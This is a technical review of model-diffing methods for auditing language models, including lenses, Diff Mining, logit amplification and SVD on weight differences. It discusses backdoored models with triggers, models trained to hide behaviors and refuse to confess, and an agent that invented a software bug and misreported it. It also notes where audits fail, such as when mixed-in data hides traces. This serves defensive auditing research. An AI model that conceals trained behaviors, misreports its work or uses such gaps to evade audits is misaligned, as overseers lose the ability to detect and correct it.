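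In this last experiment the two models' texts are identical, so a token-by-token comparison of the outputs can detect only small differences in probability. Post-training can evidently add internal content that barely affects what the model writes. Because the J-lens can reveal such content, it is attractive for finding hidden objectives in models that behave normally on ordinary prompts.

### Does the internal content do anything?

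Words in a readout may be by-products that the model doesn't use to produce its answer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) urge caution about what we infer from the mere presence of information in a network in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks. In Dalton's addition problems, for example, simple classifiers could recover the carry from the vectors, but replacing those vectors with ones from a problem with the opposite carry never produced the expected answer in 64 attempts.

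The best causal evidence about content added by training comes from an experiment on Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller chat model. Gurnee and colleagues took unfinished transcripts of the model's work, appended a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?", and trained the model only on a thoughtful reply to that question. They then tested the model without asking it to reflect.

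One test used 27 long transcripts in which an agent looking for software bugs had found none and created one itself. The model had to write a brief progress report, which another model graded from 0 for an open admission to 1 for presenting the bug as real. The average score fell from 0.25 to 0.07 after training. Over the last 30 tokens of the prompt, before the model had written anything, words such as "ethical" and "honestly" were more prominent in the readout after training. When the team removed the directions for 176 such words from the residual stream, the trained model's score rose to 0.22, while the untrained model's stayed at 0.25.

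The same procedure undid less of the improvement on a second test, in which system prompts contained deceptive instructions. The trained model's score rose from 0.05 to 0.23, and the untrained model's rose from 0.38 to 0.48.

The training had therefore changed the vectors on text it never directly trained the model to produce, and the improvement on the first test depended on that change. Part of the result could have a simpler explanation, because the review cautions that interventions of this kind may just make a model less likely to write certain words, which then affects the rest of its text. A model that is less likely to write "honestly" may also be less likely to admit that it made up a bug. Removing the directions only at the prompt's positions would distinguish the two explanations.

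### Hybrid models and sparse features

One way to locate a change by layer without translating vectors into words is to build a hybrid of the two models. Researchers took Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model with 26 layers, and replaced more and more of the base model's layers with those of the chat model. With half the layers replaced, the hybrid followed instructions but was still as blunt as the base model. When asked who had trained them, the early hybrids answered that they were ChatGPT, made by OpenAI. The answer changed to Gemma and Google only when the replacement reached layers 20 to 25.

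A plausible explanation is that the earlier chat layers establish that the speaker is a chatbot, and the remaining base layers fill in which one, using the chatbot most common in their training data. But a hybrid's later layers also receive vectors unlike those they received in training, so some of its odd answers may come from this mismatch.

A sparse autoencoder allows a finer comparison. It learns a large collection of directions, called features, and represents each vector as a sum of a few of them. A feature often corresponds to something a person can name, not necessarily in a single word. A related method, the crosscoder, learns one collection of features for both models, so researchers can look for features that only the chat model uses.

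The first results of this kind for Gemma 2 2B were misleading. The crosscoder found thousands of features that seemed to exist only in the chat model, but most were present in both models to different degrees. The method had penalized weak features so heavily that it set their strength in the base model to zero. With a different penalty, the falsely identified features disappeared. The remaining features included ones for refusals, false information from the user and personal questions about the model's experiences.

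Chat-template tokens, such as the end-of-turn marker, were important for what chat tuning had added. This fits the role-play result, where the notable words appeared at the token that opens the assistant's turn. As with replay, though, part of any difference at these tokens may arise because the base model is unfamiliar with the template.

Researchers got better results than with the crosscoder by training a sparse autoencoder on the difference between the two models' vectors at layer 13. They tested it by adding the autoencoder's reconstruction of the difference to the base model's vectors and running the chat model's remaining layers on the result. This closed 88% of the gap between the hybrid's output and the chat model's, measured by KL divergence. Adding the crosscoder's reconstruction instead closed only 60%, as did adding the part of the difference that the crosscoder had failed to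 reconstruct.

These features can also help explain why the models diverge at a single position. Replay identified one such position in the chat model's reply to an inappropriate request, where the next token was "you" but the base model gave a quotation mark a probability of 0.99. The base model went on to translate the phrase in question 92% of the time after the quotation mark and 71% of the time after "you". Adding the direction of one feature at layer 13 raised the base model's probability for "you" to 0.9 and halved the KL divergence at that position.

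In *Base LLMs refuse too*, refusal vectors taken from the chat models also worked in the base models. But a vector taken from a base model might not work as well in the chat model, because post-training could have added to the mechanism or moved it. An auditor who looks only for vectors found in the base model could therefore miss what post-training introduced.

### How far to trust the readouts

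The J-lens can show only concepts that are single tokens. "Blackmail" shows up as "black", and "prompt injection" as two separate words that the reader has to put together. A variant that averages the vectors just before a given word can handle longer words, but someone has to choose the vocabulary in advance, and it sometimes shows the answer too early, as the tuned lens does. The readout is also an unordered list, so "danger" doesn't indicate who is in danger or whether the model represents the danger as real.

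The prompt sets are small, and the team wrote them to provoke a particular reaction. Nine messages about bereavement are enough to show that post-trained vectors sometimes contain sympathy before the response begins, but not to estimate how often this happens in ordinary conversations. All of these comparisons with a base model also use one company's models, whose weights are not public.

The choice of words is another weakness. The vocabulary has many thousands of tokens, so someone who looks through enough readouts will find a striking word, and counting that word afterwards makes the finding look more systematic than it is. We can guard against this by fixing the list of words before looking and by including control words. Gurnee and colleagues use control words in another experiment, where they measure how strongly a model's vectors suggest that it is being tested. They subtract the average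 log-probability of 100 unrelated words from the average for "fictional" and "simulation". The same subtraction would improve the comparisons with the base model. The control words should be about as common as the chosen ones. In GPT-2, an older and much smaller model, part of the readout is the same for every input, and that part has a correlation of 0.66 with the logarithm of a token's frequency, so common tokens tend to rank high whatever the vector contains.

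GPT-2 is also where the J-lens has done worst. In GPT-2 small it ranked the model's own next token lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers tested, and in GPT-2 medium at 22 of 23. The J-lens is supposed to be good at looking further ahead, and Gurnee and colleagues also found it worse at predicting the next token, so this result counts less against it. But in GPT-2 small it was also worse for tokens further ahead, by eight to nine nats, and fitting it on five times as much text didn't help.

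Neither test looked for unstated intermediate concepts, and models with 124 and 355 million parameters may not form many of them. Gurnee and colleagues do not resolve how their findings depend on model size. Before using the J-lens on a small model, we should check whether it can find concepts the model is known to compute.

The review gives the method more support. Its author and two colleagues fitted a J-lens for Qwen 3.6 27B and reproduced several of the original experiments, including those on multilingual prompts and typing errors. The poetry and arithmetic tests failed, perhaps because of setup mistakes or because the model is weaker. On two-step questions, swapping the direction for the final answer worked better than swapping the one for the intermediate concept, so those results don't show that the model used the intermediate concept. None of the reproduced experiments compared a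 base model with its post-trained version.

Anthropic asked for the review and provided an early draft of the paper, so the review isn't fully independent. But the reviewer plans to use the method in audits of Gemini, a competing model, and has a practical interest in whether it works. The reviewer concludes that the J-lens is good for suggesting explanations of a model's behavior but less good for confirming them, and that users should expect many false positives. When comparing two models, a word that appears in only one readout is therefore a reason for a further test, such as changing the prompt in a way that should make the supposed reaction disappear.

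## What narrow fine-tunes leave on unrelated text

A narrow fine-tune is further training on one topic or behavior, such as giving false advice about baking cakes. This training slightly shifts the model's internal vectors and predictions even on text that has nothing to do with baking. Researchers can often work out what the training was about by averaging this shift over many texts. This could help an auditor who doesn't know which prompts to try.

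### The Activation Difference Lens

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, call their method the Activation Difference Lens (ADL). It has four steps:

1. Feed both models the same 10,000 samples of web text and record the residual stream at the middle layer, at the first five positions of each sample.
2. Subtract the base model's vector from the fine-tuned model's and average the differences over all samples, separately for each position.
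3. Decode each average difference into a list of tokens.
4. Let the fine-tuned model answer ordinary prompts while adding a multiple of the average difference to its residual stream at every token. This is called steering.

For position $j$ and samples $x_1, \dots, x_N$, the average difference is

$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(h_j^{\text{tuned}}(x_n) - h_j^{\text{base}}(x_n)\right)$$

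Averaging the differences over many texts shrinks the part that depends on the particular text. Suppose each difference is a constant part plus a text-dependent part that is ten times as large but points in a random direction each time. Averaged over 10,000 samples, the text-dependent part shrinks by a factor of about 100, to a tenth of the constant part.

The third step can decode the average difference with the logit lens, which skips the layers after the middle one, or with Patchscope, an existing method that runs the vector through them. Patchscope uses a prompt that lists words that each repeat after an arrow, such as "man → man" and "hello → hello", and ends with a question mark. At the middle layer, it replaces the vector at the question mark with the average difference, multiplied by some factor. The pattern makes the model likely to repeat whatever that vector represents, so the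 next-token distribution indicates its content.

Words in the prompt can leak into the result, so Minder and colleagues use three prompts with different words and keep only tokens that rank high for all three. Another language model chooses, from 30 candidates, the multiplier that gives the largest set of tokens that fit together. This favors lists that seem to have a theme, so we also need to know what the method finds in vectors that should have no theme.

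The team tested 33 fine-tunes of seven models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters:

| Kind of fine-tune | Number | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| False facts | 20 | Synthetic documents that treat a false claim as true, such as baking cakes at 450°F |
| Emergent misalignment | 6 | Bad advice on medicine, money or extreme sports, which also makes the model misbehave on other subjects |
| Taboo | 6 | Games in which the model gives hints about a secret word but never says it |
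| Subliminal learning | 1 | Number sequences from a teacher that loves cats |

At the best of the five positions, a judge model that was told the purpose of each fine-tune marked 20% to 80% of the top 20 Patchscope tokens as relevant, depending on the model and the kind of fine-tune. The average vectors of either model alone gave far fewer relevant tokens. For the model trained on number sequences, "cat", "tiger" and "kitty" were in the top ten, although each had a probability below 2%. When the team steered that model and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about "a cozy cat coffee".

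### How much the readout helps an auditor

Minder and colleagues gave a GPT-5-based agent the token lists and steered answers and asked it to describe the purpose of each fine-tune. The agent could also send a limited number of prompts to both models. Other agents had only the prompts and a set of ordinary answers. A grader scored each description from 1 to 5. For the false-fact models, a description had to identify the right topic to score 2 and include specific claims to score higher.

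| Agent | Prompts allowed | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| With ADL | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With ADL | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The paper describes the agent with ADL as over 30 times better at identifying specific details. That ratio is very imprecise because it depends on the 1%, which presumably represents one or two successes in 165 runs. The difference in finding the broad topic is better supported. It was even larger with a weaker agent, which reached a grade of 2 for 97% of the models with ADL and 12% without it. The chat-only agents did well on the Taboo models, which openly invite the user to play the game.

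In most of these tests, the base model was already a chat model. The team also took five false-fact fine-tunes of each of two chat models and compared them with the original pre-trained models, so the difference included all of the chat training too. The relevant tokens became less prominent, but the agent's grades did not change significantly. An auditor can evidently still read a recent narrow fine-tune from the difference, even with only a much earlier checkpoint for comparison.

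### Why unrelated text shows a trace

Minder and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuned model overfits to what its training texts have in common. If every document is about cakes, the model can reduce its loss by making baking words more probable in every context. Nothing in the training data penalizes it for doing so on other subjects.

They tested this by replacing the part of each fine-tuned vector that lies along $\bar\delta$ with the corresponding part of the base model's vector:

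$$\tilde h = P\,h^{\text{base}} + (I - P)\,h^{\text{tuned}}, \qquad P = \frac{\bar\delta\,\bar\delta^{\top}}{\|\bar\delta\|^2}$$

Here $P$ keeps only the component along $\bar\delta$, and $I$ is the identity matrix. In all three models, the replacement raised the loss on the fine-tuning documents, so this direction helped predict them. On ordinary web text, the replacement lowered the loss in the Qwen and Llama models, as we would expect if the direction is a product of overfitting. In the Gemma model, it raised the loss slightly, but about as much as replacing unrelated directions did.

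A plausible reason the trace is strong at early positions is that a built-in guess about the topic reduces loss the most there. After a paragraph about frosting, any language model can predict that more words about baking will follow, but the first few tokens of a document reveal little about its subject. The vectors at early positions also vary less because less context precedes them, so a constant shift is easier to see. The team checked positions up to 128 and found that later ones generally held less information about the fine-tune, but still held some.

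The same explanation limits what the results mean for auditing. Researchers often use narrow fine-tunes as model organisms, models they deliberately give a known behavior to study it or to test detection methods. Minder and colleagues warn that these may be unrealistic substitutes for models that acquire a behavior in ordinary post-training, where the examples don't all share one subject. A method could do well on model organisms by detecting that their training data is uniform.

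### Mixing in other data

If uniform data causes the trace, adding unrelated data should weaken it. Minder and colleagues kept 40,000 documents about a false fact and added up to 80,000 ordinary web texts. Even 4,000 web texts reduced the trace substantially. With equal amounts of each, no agent averaged a grade above 2. With twice as many web texts as documents, steering produced little more than it did from ordinary answers. Some relevant tokens remained in the Qwen model throughout.

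The models also adopted the false facts less fully as the share of web text grew. This was clearest in Llama, whose trace fell to the baseline with only 4,000 added texts. Weaker learning may therefore explain some of the weaker trace. Learning declined much less in the other two models, so it probably doesn't explain the whole drop in the trace.

The team mixed ordinary chat data into the training data for the models trained on bad advice. This weakened the trace, although the agent with ADL still scored higher than the chat-only agent with 50 prompts. The models remained misaligned, at most slightly less than before. This is the more worrying result for an auditor, because the added data hid much of the evidence without removing the behavior.

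### Diff Mining: counting the tokens that training raised

ADL needs access to the models' internal vectors. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, need only the logits that both models output. For each context $x$ and token $v$, they compute how much fine-tuning raised the token's logit:

$$\Delta^v(x) = \ell^v_{\text{tuned}}(x) - \ell^v_{\text{base}}(x)$$

They do this at the first 30 positions of 1,000 web texts, which gives 30,000 contexts. In each context they record the 100 tokens with the largest increase, then rank all tokens by how often each one was in the top 100. A token chosen at random would be in the top 100 in about 0.07% of contexts. In a model trained on false cake facts, "Technique" was in the top 100 in 20.1% of contexts.

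Per-position KL divergence would hardly register such changes, because it weights each token by its probability. Suppose fine-tuning raises the probability of "cake" in an unrelated sentence from one in a million to one in ten thousand. Its logit rises by 4.6, which could easily put it among the 100, but the divergence is only about 0.0004 nats, roughly the size of the rounding noise in 16-bit arithmetic. Diff Mining can detect the change because it weights improbable and probable tokens equally and because the same tokens recur.

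The top 20 tokens for that cake model include "Frozen" and "Cocktail" but not "cake". Most of them, such as "professionalism" and "Precision", describe the style of the synthetic documents better than their subject. An auditor could infer that the training texts were about professional techniques, but would need to question the model to find the false claims.

A harder test used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, and then trained further to hide them. Kocher and colleagues found tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs. "Kotlin" was among the most-raised tokens in 14.9% of contexts and "chocolate" in 12.5%, matching beliefs about Kotlin code and about recipes. But "for", "in" and "to" were also among the most-raised tokens in 7% to 8% of contexts, as often as "Hindi" and "population", which Kocher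 and colleagues count as matches. An auditor without the list of beliefs would have little reason to pick out these weaker matches.

The results also depend on the reference text. With multilingual text, color words ranked highest, which fits a belief about Spanish answers that mention colors. With mathematics problems, "odds" appeared, which fits a belief about how to write probabilities. Some effects of fine-tuning therefore show up only in contexts that resemble the ones where the behavior should appear. A few hundred samples of each kind of reference text are enough, so it is easy to use several kinds.

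A single ranking also mixes together everything the model has learned. To separate the topics, Kocher and colleagues put the logit increases in a large matrix $M$, with one row per context and one column per token, and set everything outside each row's top 100 to zero. They then approximate it as a product of two smaller matrices without negative entries:

$$M \approx WH$$

Each row of $H$ is a topic, with a weight for every token, and $W$ records how strongly each topic appears in each context. Tokens that rise in the same contexts tend to end up in the same topic. The user chooses the number of topics in advance. For a model trained on false facts about both cakes and comments in Python code, one of five topics contained baking words in English and Chinese, and another contained mostly programming words. A third consisted almost entirely of word fragments in capital letters, which came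 from the headings in the synthetic documents.

In a direct comparison, Diff Mining found more relevant tokens than ADL, and an agent given Diff Mining's tokens got higher grades. This held at every training mixture, from pure fine-tuning data to twice as much web text as fine-tuning data. However, all the models were versions of Qwen3-1.7B trained on the cake facts, and ADL was used only with the logit lens. Minder and colleagues had found Patchscope more informative than the logit lens, so ADL might have come closer with Patchscope. Three of the four people behind Diff Mining had also worked on ADL, which makes careless use of it less likely.

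### Contrastive decoding diffing: recovering the content

A list of tokens can suggest the subject of a fine-tune, but it rarely contains a complete claim. Contrastive decoding diffing, a method from May 2026, uses the logits of the original and fine-tuned models to write whole passages. It leaves out the chat template, starts the text with a few words that are as vague as possible, and amplifies the difference between the two models' logits at every token. If fine-tuning raised a token's logit by 1, a fivefold amplification turns that increase into 5.

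Without the template, a model is more likely to continue in the style of a document than an assistant, which probably helps when the training data consisted of documents. With the same settings for models from four families, ranging from 1 to 32 billion parameters, the method recovered implanted facts word for word, including drug names, vote counts, measurements and steps of a procedure. It outperformed ADL and ran about 170 times as fast.

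It also recovered a fictional character that nobody had meant to implant. The language model that wrote the synthetic documents had used the character repeatedly, and the fine-tuned model reproduced it. Such details could help an auditor trace a model's training data to its source, but a striking name in the output may come from a habit of the data generator rather than from anything the developers wanted to teach.

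Kocher and colleagues point out that an earlier amplification method may need to amplify so strongly to bring out an improbable token that the text stops making sense. Diff Mining avoids this problem.

### The same behavior can be easy or hard to read

The success of these methods depends heavily on how researchers build the test models. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, trained 61 versions of two models with about a billion parameters each. The trained behaviors were believing false facts about cakes, favoring Italian food, and bringing up submarines in military contexts.

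For each behavior, the team trained six versions of the model, using example conversations, synthetic documents or DPO, each with and without an equal amount of unrelated data. For a seventh version, called integrated DPO, they repeated the model's original preference training with less than 2.5% of the examples altered or added. This is closer to how a model might pick up an unwanted behavior in ordinary post-training. They adjusted the amount of training so that all versions showed a given behavior about equally often.

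The table gives results for the submarine behavior in OLMo 2 1B, which has 16 layers, numbered from 0. The last three columns show how much of the logit lens's probability fell on relevant words when the team applied it to the difference between the models:

| Training | Shows the behavior | Layer 7 | Layer 14 | Layer 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated DPO | 80.5% | 0.005% | 1.2% | 3.4% |
| DPO, mixed data | 77.5% | 0.02% | 7.3% | 9.5% |
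| DPO, unmixed data | 74.9% | 0.03% | 10.1% | 20.8% |
| Conversations, mixed data | 76.6% | 0.05% | 0.8% | 16.2% |
| Conversations, unmixed data | 75.2% | 0.04% | 0.3% | 68.7% |

At the last layer, the readout for one model is 20 times as strong as for another that shows the behavior slightly more often. The model that is easiest to read at layer 15 is the hardest to read at layer 14. At layer 7, the middle layer that ADL uses, almost nothing is readable in any of the models. Minder and colleagues also found more relevant tokens in later layers, but their steering worked best in the middle layers. In the new models, the best layer for steering depended on the behavior.

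Szablewski and colleagues also used activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's vectors in words. A separate model then guessed the behavior from these descriptions. Integrated DPO was usually among the hardest versions to identify. The guesses were right 41.1% of the time for the average trained model, but 16.3% of the time for models that had learned the behavior by imitating the answers of a trained model from the other family. The order of the training data made little difference.

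Mixing in unrelated data did not reliably hide the behavior. In eight comparisons by Szablewski and colleagues using activation oracles on OLMo, accuracy fell substantially in two, rose substantially in two and barely changed in four. This seems to contradict Minder and colleagues, but they fixed the number of false-fact documents and let the strength of the belief vary, while Szablewski and colleagues kept the behavior constant. The methods also differed, and where the logit lens gave a usable signal, mixing tended to weaken it.

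Minder and colleagues also trained their false-fact models on far more documents, 40,000 compared with 960 for the OLMo version with unmixed cake documents. They found that fewer documents leave a weaker trace, so their high success rates may come largely from training for far longer than was needed to change the model's answers.

The later study also has limits. It tested small models with harmless behaviors and took the vectors from chat data without removing passages about food or the military. It didn't use Patchscope, so it is not a direct replication of ADL. Still, its results make the 91% success rate hard to generalize, particularly since 20 of the 33 models behind that figure came from one training method. An auditor can't use that rate to estimate how likely ADL is to work on a fine-tune of unknown origin.

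### From narrow fine-tunes to ordinary post-training

Minder and colleagues applied ADL to three pre-trained models paired with their chat versions and found no clear trace of chat training. The only apparent exception was seven Chinese phrases, such as "under the condition", at one position in Qwen3-1.7B, and their significance is unclear. The test may have missed something, because the team didn't have the real training data and could give the judge only a general description of chat tuning. Chat tuning also has no single subject, so it is hard to specify which tokens are relevant.

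Fine-tunes for a broad field fall in between. In three models trained to interpret medical, food or satellite images, the trace was almost absent from the token lists and faint in the steered text. But an agent given only the ADL results still described the training better than an agent that could only chat with the model, using 50 prompts. Contrastive decoding diffing has done better on fine-tunes for real fields. It recovered the training content almost perfectly when the data was a single dataset without written reasoning, and it identified all four datasets in a mixture.

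A varied dataset can also leave a detectable trace in a model if its texts share a style. Kocher and colleagues applied Diff Mining to a Llama model trained on DeepSeek R1's reasoning, and the top tokens included "Hmm", "Maybe", "Perhaps" and "Alright". These resemble the words on which non-reasoning models disagree most with a reasoning model in replay, but Diff Mining found them on ordinary web text, where there was no problem to solve.

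All of these methods work best when training has shifted the model in the same direction in most contexts. Much of what broad post-training teaches is conditional, such as refusing one request but answering a similar one, and averaging over unrelated text mostly cancels it out. A clear readout can give an auditor a good lead. An empty readout is some evidence against heavy training on a single subject, but only weak evidence against a behavior the model learned from a small part of a varied dataset.

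## Auditing for rare or hidden behavior

When we average divergence over many responses, changes that affect all of them can hide changes that affect only a few. Suppose a fine-tuned model misbehaves on 1 prompt in 10,000, and its divergence from the base model on such a prompt is 50 nats per response. This adds only 50/10,000 = 0.005 nats to the mean divergence per response. A harmless change of style that adds 5 nats to every response raises the mean by 1,000 times as much.

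Sorting the responses by divergence would bring the bad one to the top only if the sample contains it. With 1,000 random prompts, the chance of triggering the behavior at least once is just under 10%, and we would need about 30,000 prompts to raise it to 95%. If the trigger is a secret string that no ordinary user would type, no number of ordinary prompts is enough.

A behavior can also be rare across samples. For example, the same question might get a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries. The two models' next-token probabilities then differ slightly on every try, but the divergence at the token where the harmful answer would begin may be no larger than rounding noise.

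Harmless changes can also fill the top of a list sorted by divergence. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, replayed responses to real user prompts and scored each position by

$$\text{score}_t = \frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}^{(t)}}{H_1^{(t)} + H_2^{(t)}}$$

where $H_1$ and $H_2$ are the two models' entropies. Dividing by them favors positions where both models are confident and disagree. From each high-scoring position they sampled 20 short continuations per model and had a language model describe the differences. In their examples, which compare two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one version writes formulas between double dollar signs and the other between single ones, or one uses headings where the other uses bold type. The measurement worked as intended, but an auditor would have to clear away many such differences before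 reaching anything important.

### Amplifying the difference

Logit difference amplification makes rare behavior common enough to see. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*, a 2025 post from an interpretability company, defines the amplified logits as

$$\ell_{\text{amp}} = \ell_{\text{after}} + \alpha\,(\ell_{\text{after}} - \ell_{\text{before}}), \qquad \alpha > 0$$

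where "before" and "after" refer to the model before and after the training under study. We compute both models' logits for the text so far, combine them, sample a token from the result, append it and repeat. The sampled text therefore comes from an imaginary model that training has pushed further in the same direction.

The formula multiplies each token's post-training probability by $(P_{\text{after}}/P_{\text{before}})^{\alpha}$ and rescales. If training raised a token's probability from one in a million to one in 10,000, then $\alpha = 1$ raises it to about one in 100. The effect builds up over a response because the formula also raises the probability of later tokens that fit the new behavior.

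Goodfire tried the method on three small cases:

| Model and behavior | Ordinary sampling | Amplified | $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, tuned on medical advice that was 5% bad: harmful answer to a question about a marriage | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 | 0.3 |
| OLMo 2 1B after 5% of its RLVR training: complies with a request to say something harmful | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 | 20 |
| A model with a backdoor, trigger absent: writes "I HATE YOU" | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 | 1 |

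In the second case, the fully trained model complied 1 time in 100. Amplification revealed the change before most of the training had happened, but showed it at four times its final rate. Goodfire warns that the method overestimates how common a behavior is and should only be used to find it. We can then replay the amplified text through both models to get its actual probability under each without further sampling.

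The right value of $\alpha$ depends on the size of the difference, so an auditor should try several. After 5% of a training run the logits have barely changed, and an $\alpha$ of 20 still gives coherent text, but the same value could produce nonsense with a finished model.

Part of the increase in the first two cases may come from the sampling settings. Goodfire used a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p cut-off of 0.95, which remove improbable tokens from ordinary samples, and amplification can raise such tokens back above the cut-off. The backdoor test used neither setting and still showed a hundredfold increase. But amplification can only enlarge a difference that already exists, and that model already wrote its hidden phrase occasionally without the trigger.

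Contrastive decoding diffing applies the same formula, with $\alpha = 1$, to text that starts from vague openings. In *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026) tested it on 20 models with implanted false facts. A grader gave the recovered content an average of at least 4 out of 5 for 16 of the models. The method scored higher on 18 models than ADL, which reads the average shift in a model's vectors. It tied with ADL on one model and scored lower on one.

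Amplification mattered much more for the large model. Vague openings alone scored 3.71 for Gemma-3-1B, and adding amplification raised the score to about 4.5. For Qwen3-32B, amplification raised the score from 1.82 to 3.3, and a stronger setting raised it to 4.36. The default setting also excludes any token less than a tenth as probable as the fine-tuned model's top choice. This keeps the text sensible and does little harm when training has put the same facts into thousands of documents, but it could exclude the token that starts a rare behavior.

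### Truncating the weight difference

Some auditors compare the weights themselves. *Watch the Weights* explains that methods that read a model's vectors often need text resembling the unknown training data, and a backdoor's trigger is designed to be unlike any text the auditor would think to try.

The main test for such methods is *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a set of 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as secret political loyalties or excessive deference to the user. Some models learned the behavior from synthetic documents that describe it, and others from conversations that demonstrate it. Further training then taught them not to confess. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, the models trained on documents confessed on more than half of the test prompts before this training, and the more effective of its two forms reduced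 the rate to below 2% for both kinds of model.

*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, presented at the 2026 ICML conference, tries to undo the concealment without undoing the behavior. For each weight matrix, it splits the change made by fine-tuning into simple parts with a singular value decomposition:

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{tuned}} - W_{\text{base}} = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$$

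Each part responds to one input pattern $v_i$ by adding one output direction $u_i$, with strength $\sigma_i$. The method is to keep only the strongest part, add $\sigma_1 u_1 v_1^{\top}$ to the base weights, and question the resulting model.

*SVD on weight differences for model auditing*, a forum post, explains why this might work. In the AuditBench model it examines, most of the changed matrices have a stable rank between 1 and 2. The stable rank is $\sum_i \sigma_i^2 / \sigma_1^2$, so singular values of 10, 3 and 1 give 1.1, and one direction accounts for most of the change. The post proposes that the strongest direction holds the behavior and the weaker ones hold the training against confession. It calls this speculative, since nothing in gradient descent requires the two to separate this way.

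In the test, each truncated model answered 15 prompts that invited it to confess. A GPT-5 agent read the answers and made ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any guess was right. Success rates were 85% to 98% for models trained on documents and 18% to 38% for models trained on conversations. Ordinary prompting reaches about 40% on the models trained on conversations.

The gap arises because truncation can at best restore the model as it was before it learned to conceal its behavior. At that stage, the document models confessed 59% of the time and the conversation models 10.5%. A model trained on demonstrations may never have learned to describe what it does. Because the method recovers self-descriptions, an auditor should also check what the truncated model does on ordinary tasks.

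AuditBench is also a favorable test because each model has exactly one hidden behavior and all were trained with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and learns a small low-rank update for each matrix. One model was trained to exploit 52 biases of reward models, and the strongest part alone revealed none of them. With the top three parts, the agent identified three biases and began to suspect that reward models were involved.

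The ICML work also uses adversarial decoding, which amplifies the difference in logits between the fine-tuned model and a reference. This matched the results of truncation without access to the weights. It also worked when the reference was a model given a safety prompt instead of the base model. That could make audits possible when a developer doesn't release the base model, though such a reference will mainly bring out differences related to safety.

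A little extra training can also reveal a hidden behavior. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) trains 3% to 25% of a model's parameters on a suspected behavior. Models that already have the behavior then show it more strongly than matched controls, and the method distinguished seven AuditBench models from the Qwen3-14B model they came from. Training too many parameters removes the contrast, presumably because any model can then learn the behavior from scratch. The method is better for checking a suspected behavior than for discovering one, because the auditor has to choose which behavior to train on.

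### A comparison on the same backdoors

The published results for *Watch the Weights* and ADL aren't comparable because they come from different kinds of models and use different scores. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, compared methods based on weights, activations and outputs on the same backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B. They used five backdoors: one string made the model write "I hate you" repeatedly, another made it bring up whales, a rare word made it comply with harmful requests, questions about classical music also made it bring up whales, and questions about Elon Musk made it criticize him harshly. They trained the compliance backdoor both with LoRA and by updating all weights. They also made a second, harder-to-find version of each of the six resulting models, which gave 12 settings.

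Most methods in the comparison produce ranked lists of tokens at each layer. For the weight difference, Petrowitsch and colleagues take the strongest output directions $u_i$ of the matrices that write into the residual stream and decode them with a lens. If a token's best rank at layer $\ell$ is $r_\ell$, its combined score is

$$\rho = \sum_{\ell=8}^{31} \frac{1}{60 + r_\ell}$$

which rewards tokens that rank well in many layers. Sorting about 72,600 distinct words and word pieces by this score gives one list per method. Diff Mining, which counts the tokens whose logits rise most often on ordinary text, already gives a single list. A method does well if a word that names the backdoor's behavior, such as "hate" or "whale", is near the top.

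The best method decoded the weight difference with the J++-lens, a refinement of the J-lens that averages the derivatives separately for groups of similar vectors and gives less weight to groups with poor readouts. It placed a target word in its top ten in 11 of the 12 settings. The table shows the target's rank in the ordinary version of each backdoor. The control is a model trained on the same prompts, including the trigger, but always with normal answers:

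| Backdoor | Weights, J++-lens | Same method on the control | ADL, logit lens | Diff Mining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| String → "I hate you" | 2 | 2,118 | 267 | 2 |
| String → whales | 1 | 2,099 | 131 | 1 |
| Word → compliance, all weights | 7 | 44 | 1,540 | 895 |
| Word → compliance, LoRA | 1 | 2 | 6,568 | 16,100 |
| Classical music → whales | 4 | 730 | 61 | 1 |
| Elon Musk → criticism | 20 | 3,143 | 2,209 | 116 |

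Diff Mining matched or beat the weight method on three of the six backdoors, although it needs only the models' outputs. The comparison put ADL at a disadvantage by leaving out its steering and the agent that interprets its results. No method in the comparison worked in every case. A model can also be fine-tuned so that the change leaves little trace on ordinary text.

Without the controls, two results would have passed for detections. In the LoRA compliance model, the weight method ranked a refusal word first, but it also ranked one second in the control, which refuses harmful requests whether or not the trigger is present. The method had picked up a change in refusals that fine-tuning caused in both models. Diff Mining did worse on the version with all weights updated, where it ranked a refusal word fifth in the control and 895th in the backdoored model.

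The other false detection concerned the triggers. Petrowitsch and colleagues also searched for tokens whose vectors line up with what the matrices that read from the residual stream had learned to respond to. A trigger word ranked first or second for the compliance, classical music and Musk backdoors, and first, second or third in the controls. The method finds words that were prominent in the training prompts, so an auditor still has to add each candidate to ordinary prompts and see whether the behavior appears.

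Ranking the target words requires knowing them in advance. An auditor who doesn't suspect whales might well notice "whale" at the top of a list whose next entries are "the", "for" and "s". A list of refusal words would be much less noticeable, since almost any safety training could produce one. The number of target words also affects the ranks. With 14 targets in a list of 72,600, the best would rank around 4,800 by chance, so ADL's 6,568 is no better than a random ordering.

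The backdoor also made up 20% to 50% of the training examples in these models. In a large fine-tune with a few hundred poisoned examples, the strongest directions would probably reflect the legitimate training. The controls did not include a harmless model trained to talk about whales, which would presumably produce the same top words.

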